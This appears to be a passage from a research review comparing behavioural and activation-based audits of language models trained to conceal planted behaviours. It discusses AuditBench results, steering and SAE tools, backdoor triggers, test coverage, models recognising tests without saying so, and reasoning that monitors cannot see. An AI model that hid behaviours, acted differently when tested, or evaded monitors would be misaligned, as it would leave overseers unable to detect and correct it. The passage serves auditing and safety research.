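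With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additions needed no access to activations. They used another language model to write many varied prompts and ran them in unusual ways:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |

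Without the second model to write varied prompts, these three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could use plain text continuation on its own, it never did. Much of the gain therefore came from testing a wide range of prompts automatically, which red-teamers can do without internal access.

The internal tools included SAEs, vectors that steer the model's answers, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The average effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

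| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalty for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalty for confessing | −3.8 points |

This pattern is disappointing for anyone who hopes that activations will expose what a model conceals. Auditors would most want internal tools for the models trained with a penalty, because those models confessed least, but the tools made the agent slightly worse at auditing them. One cause was that steering a model towards honesty often led it to admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. The agent's overall success rate with the steering tool was only 22.3%.

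The most encouraging result for SAEs involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 investigations using chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, while developing their tools, so the result may not carry over to new models. The agent also did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 investigations with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with a tool that began answers for the model to continue.

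The SAE tool didn't search for new internal states, either. It reported the strongest features on the same 50 general prompts for every model. If none of those prompts came close to triggering the hidden behaviour, the tool could reveal little about it. The SAE was also built for the original Llama model, so it may have had no feature for something the model learned later. AuditBench is good evidence about reading activations, but it doesn't show whether looking for uncovered features would have produced better prompts.

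### When internal access is worth having

*Pando* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. An internal tool can seem useful only because it prompts the auditor to ask better questions, which the auditor could have asked without it. To control for this, the benchmark gives internal methods and prompting the same budget and the same set of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were missing or misleading, using gradients to trace which parts of the input affected the decision did help, but most internal methods still failed because their output didn't separate the features that drove the decision from the others.

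*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the first half of this explanation. In audits of models with planted biases, auditors without internal access did better when a model put its bias into words more often (rank correlation 0.79), which suggests that behavioural audits depend heavily on models describing their own behaviour.

These results suggest that internal access is most useful when a model's outputs hide the reasons for its decisions, provided that the tool identifies the features behind those decisions. The AuditBench tools may not have identified them. A plain coverage score doesn't, because it gives equal weight to features that determine the answer and features that only register the topic.

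*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second language model to reconstruct the activations from the description. Agents given these descriptions outperformed other methods on a test that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

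That last finding matters because most of the other evidence comes from planted behaviour, which may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations, while behaviour that develops throughout training could be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that tools that help with planted behaviour may not help with behaviour that arises naturally.

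### What the training data and the tests both lack

A backdoor can leave a neuron inactive during testing because the training data contained the trigger and the user's tests did not. Coverage can detect that mismatch, but not the gaps shared by training and test data that *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* warns about, such as snow missing from both sets of images. A better coverage criterion would not solve this problem, since every such criterion measures only the network's internals.

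Comparing the features active in the tests with those active in real conversations would help developers find gaps in the tests, even for subjects that were rare in the training data. But this depends on the model having a distinct feature for the subject. If the model represents a new drug only with a general feature for medicines, developers have no separate feature for that drug to find.

Random testing can provide evidence of safety by putting an upper limit on how often a model fails. If a model fails in a share p of real conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 10,000 random conversations without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. No comparable formula converts 98% feature coverage into a limit on the failure rate, because the remaining 2% of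 features could be harmless or could include those behind the model's most dangerous behaviour.

The formula applies only to a random sample of real use. A coverage search doesn't pick prompts at random, so the failure rate among those prompts isn't a valid estimate of the failure rate in real use. Running more tests doesn't fix this. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* cites a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten, because of how its participants were chosen.

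Random sampling is also bad at finding very rare behaviour. If a trigger appears in one conversation in a million, 10,000 random conversations have only a 1% chance of including it. So red-teamers search for rare behaviour deliberately, and guidance from activations is appealing even though the resulting score can't show that a model is safe.

### Covering a feature and understanding it

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* describes a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them. Photographs of ships at sea would activate its neurons for both hulls and water, so a coverage report would mark both as tested. Even if every answer were correct, the report would not show that the classifier relies on the water, or that it would fail on a ship in a dry dock. A person who understood how the classifier works could predict that failure before seeing a wrong answer.

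A fuzzer can find an input that causes a failure without explaining the mechanism behind it. Liu and colleagues removed backdoors without finding the trigger or working out how the network recognised it. Computing a coverage score doesn't require understanding the mechanism either, because the score only records whether an activation passed a threshold.

Explanations help red-teamers when they lead to predictions. In the AuditBench case about regulation, the features suggested a subject, and the agent guessed the model's views and confirmed the guess by questioning it. This depended on knowing what the features meant, which a percentage of covered features would not have shown. If neurons are as easy to describe and predict as Tigges and colleagues report, a list of uncovered neurons with descriptions could support the same kind of reasoning on a larger scale. However, the descriptions would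 need checking. The training of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful ones, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with independent methods.

A complete explanation of a large model is unlikely soon. Nanda and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

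Lindsey's reasons also matter for comparing internal and behavioural audits, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, the methods that did best in AuditBench could become less effective, and red-teamers would have to rely more on activations. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in some of its monitoring of deployed models, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
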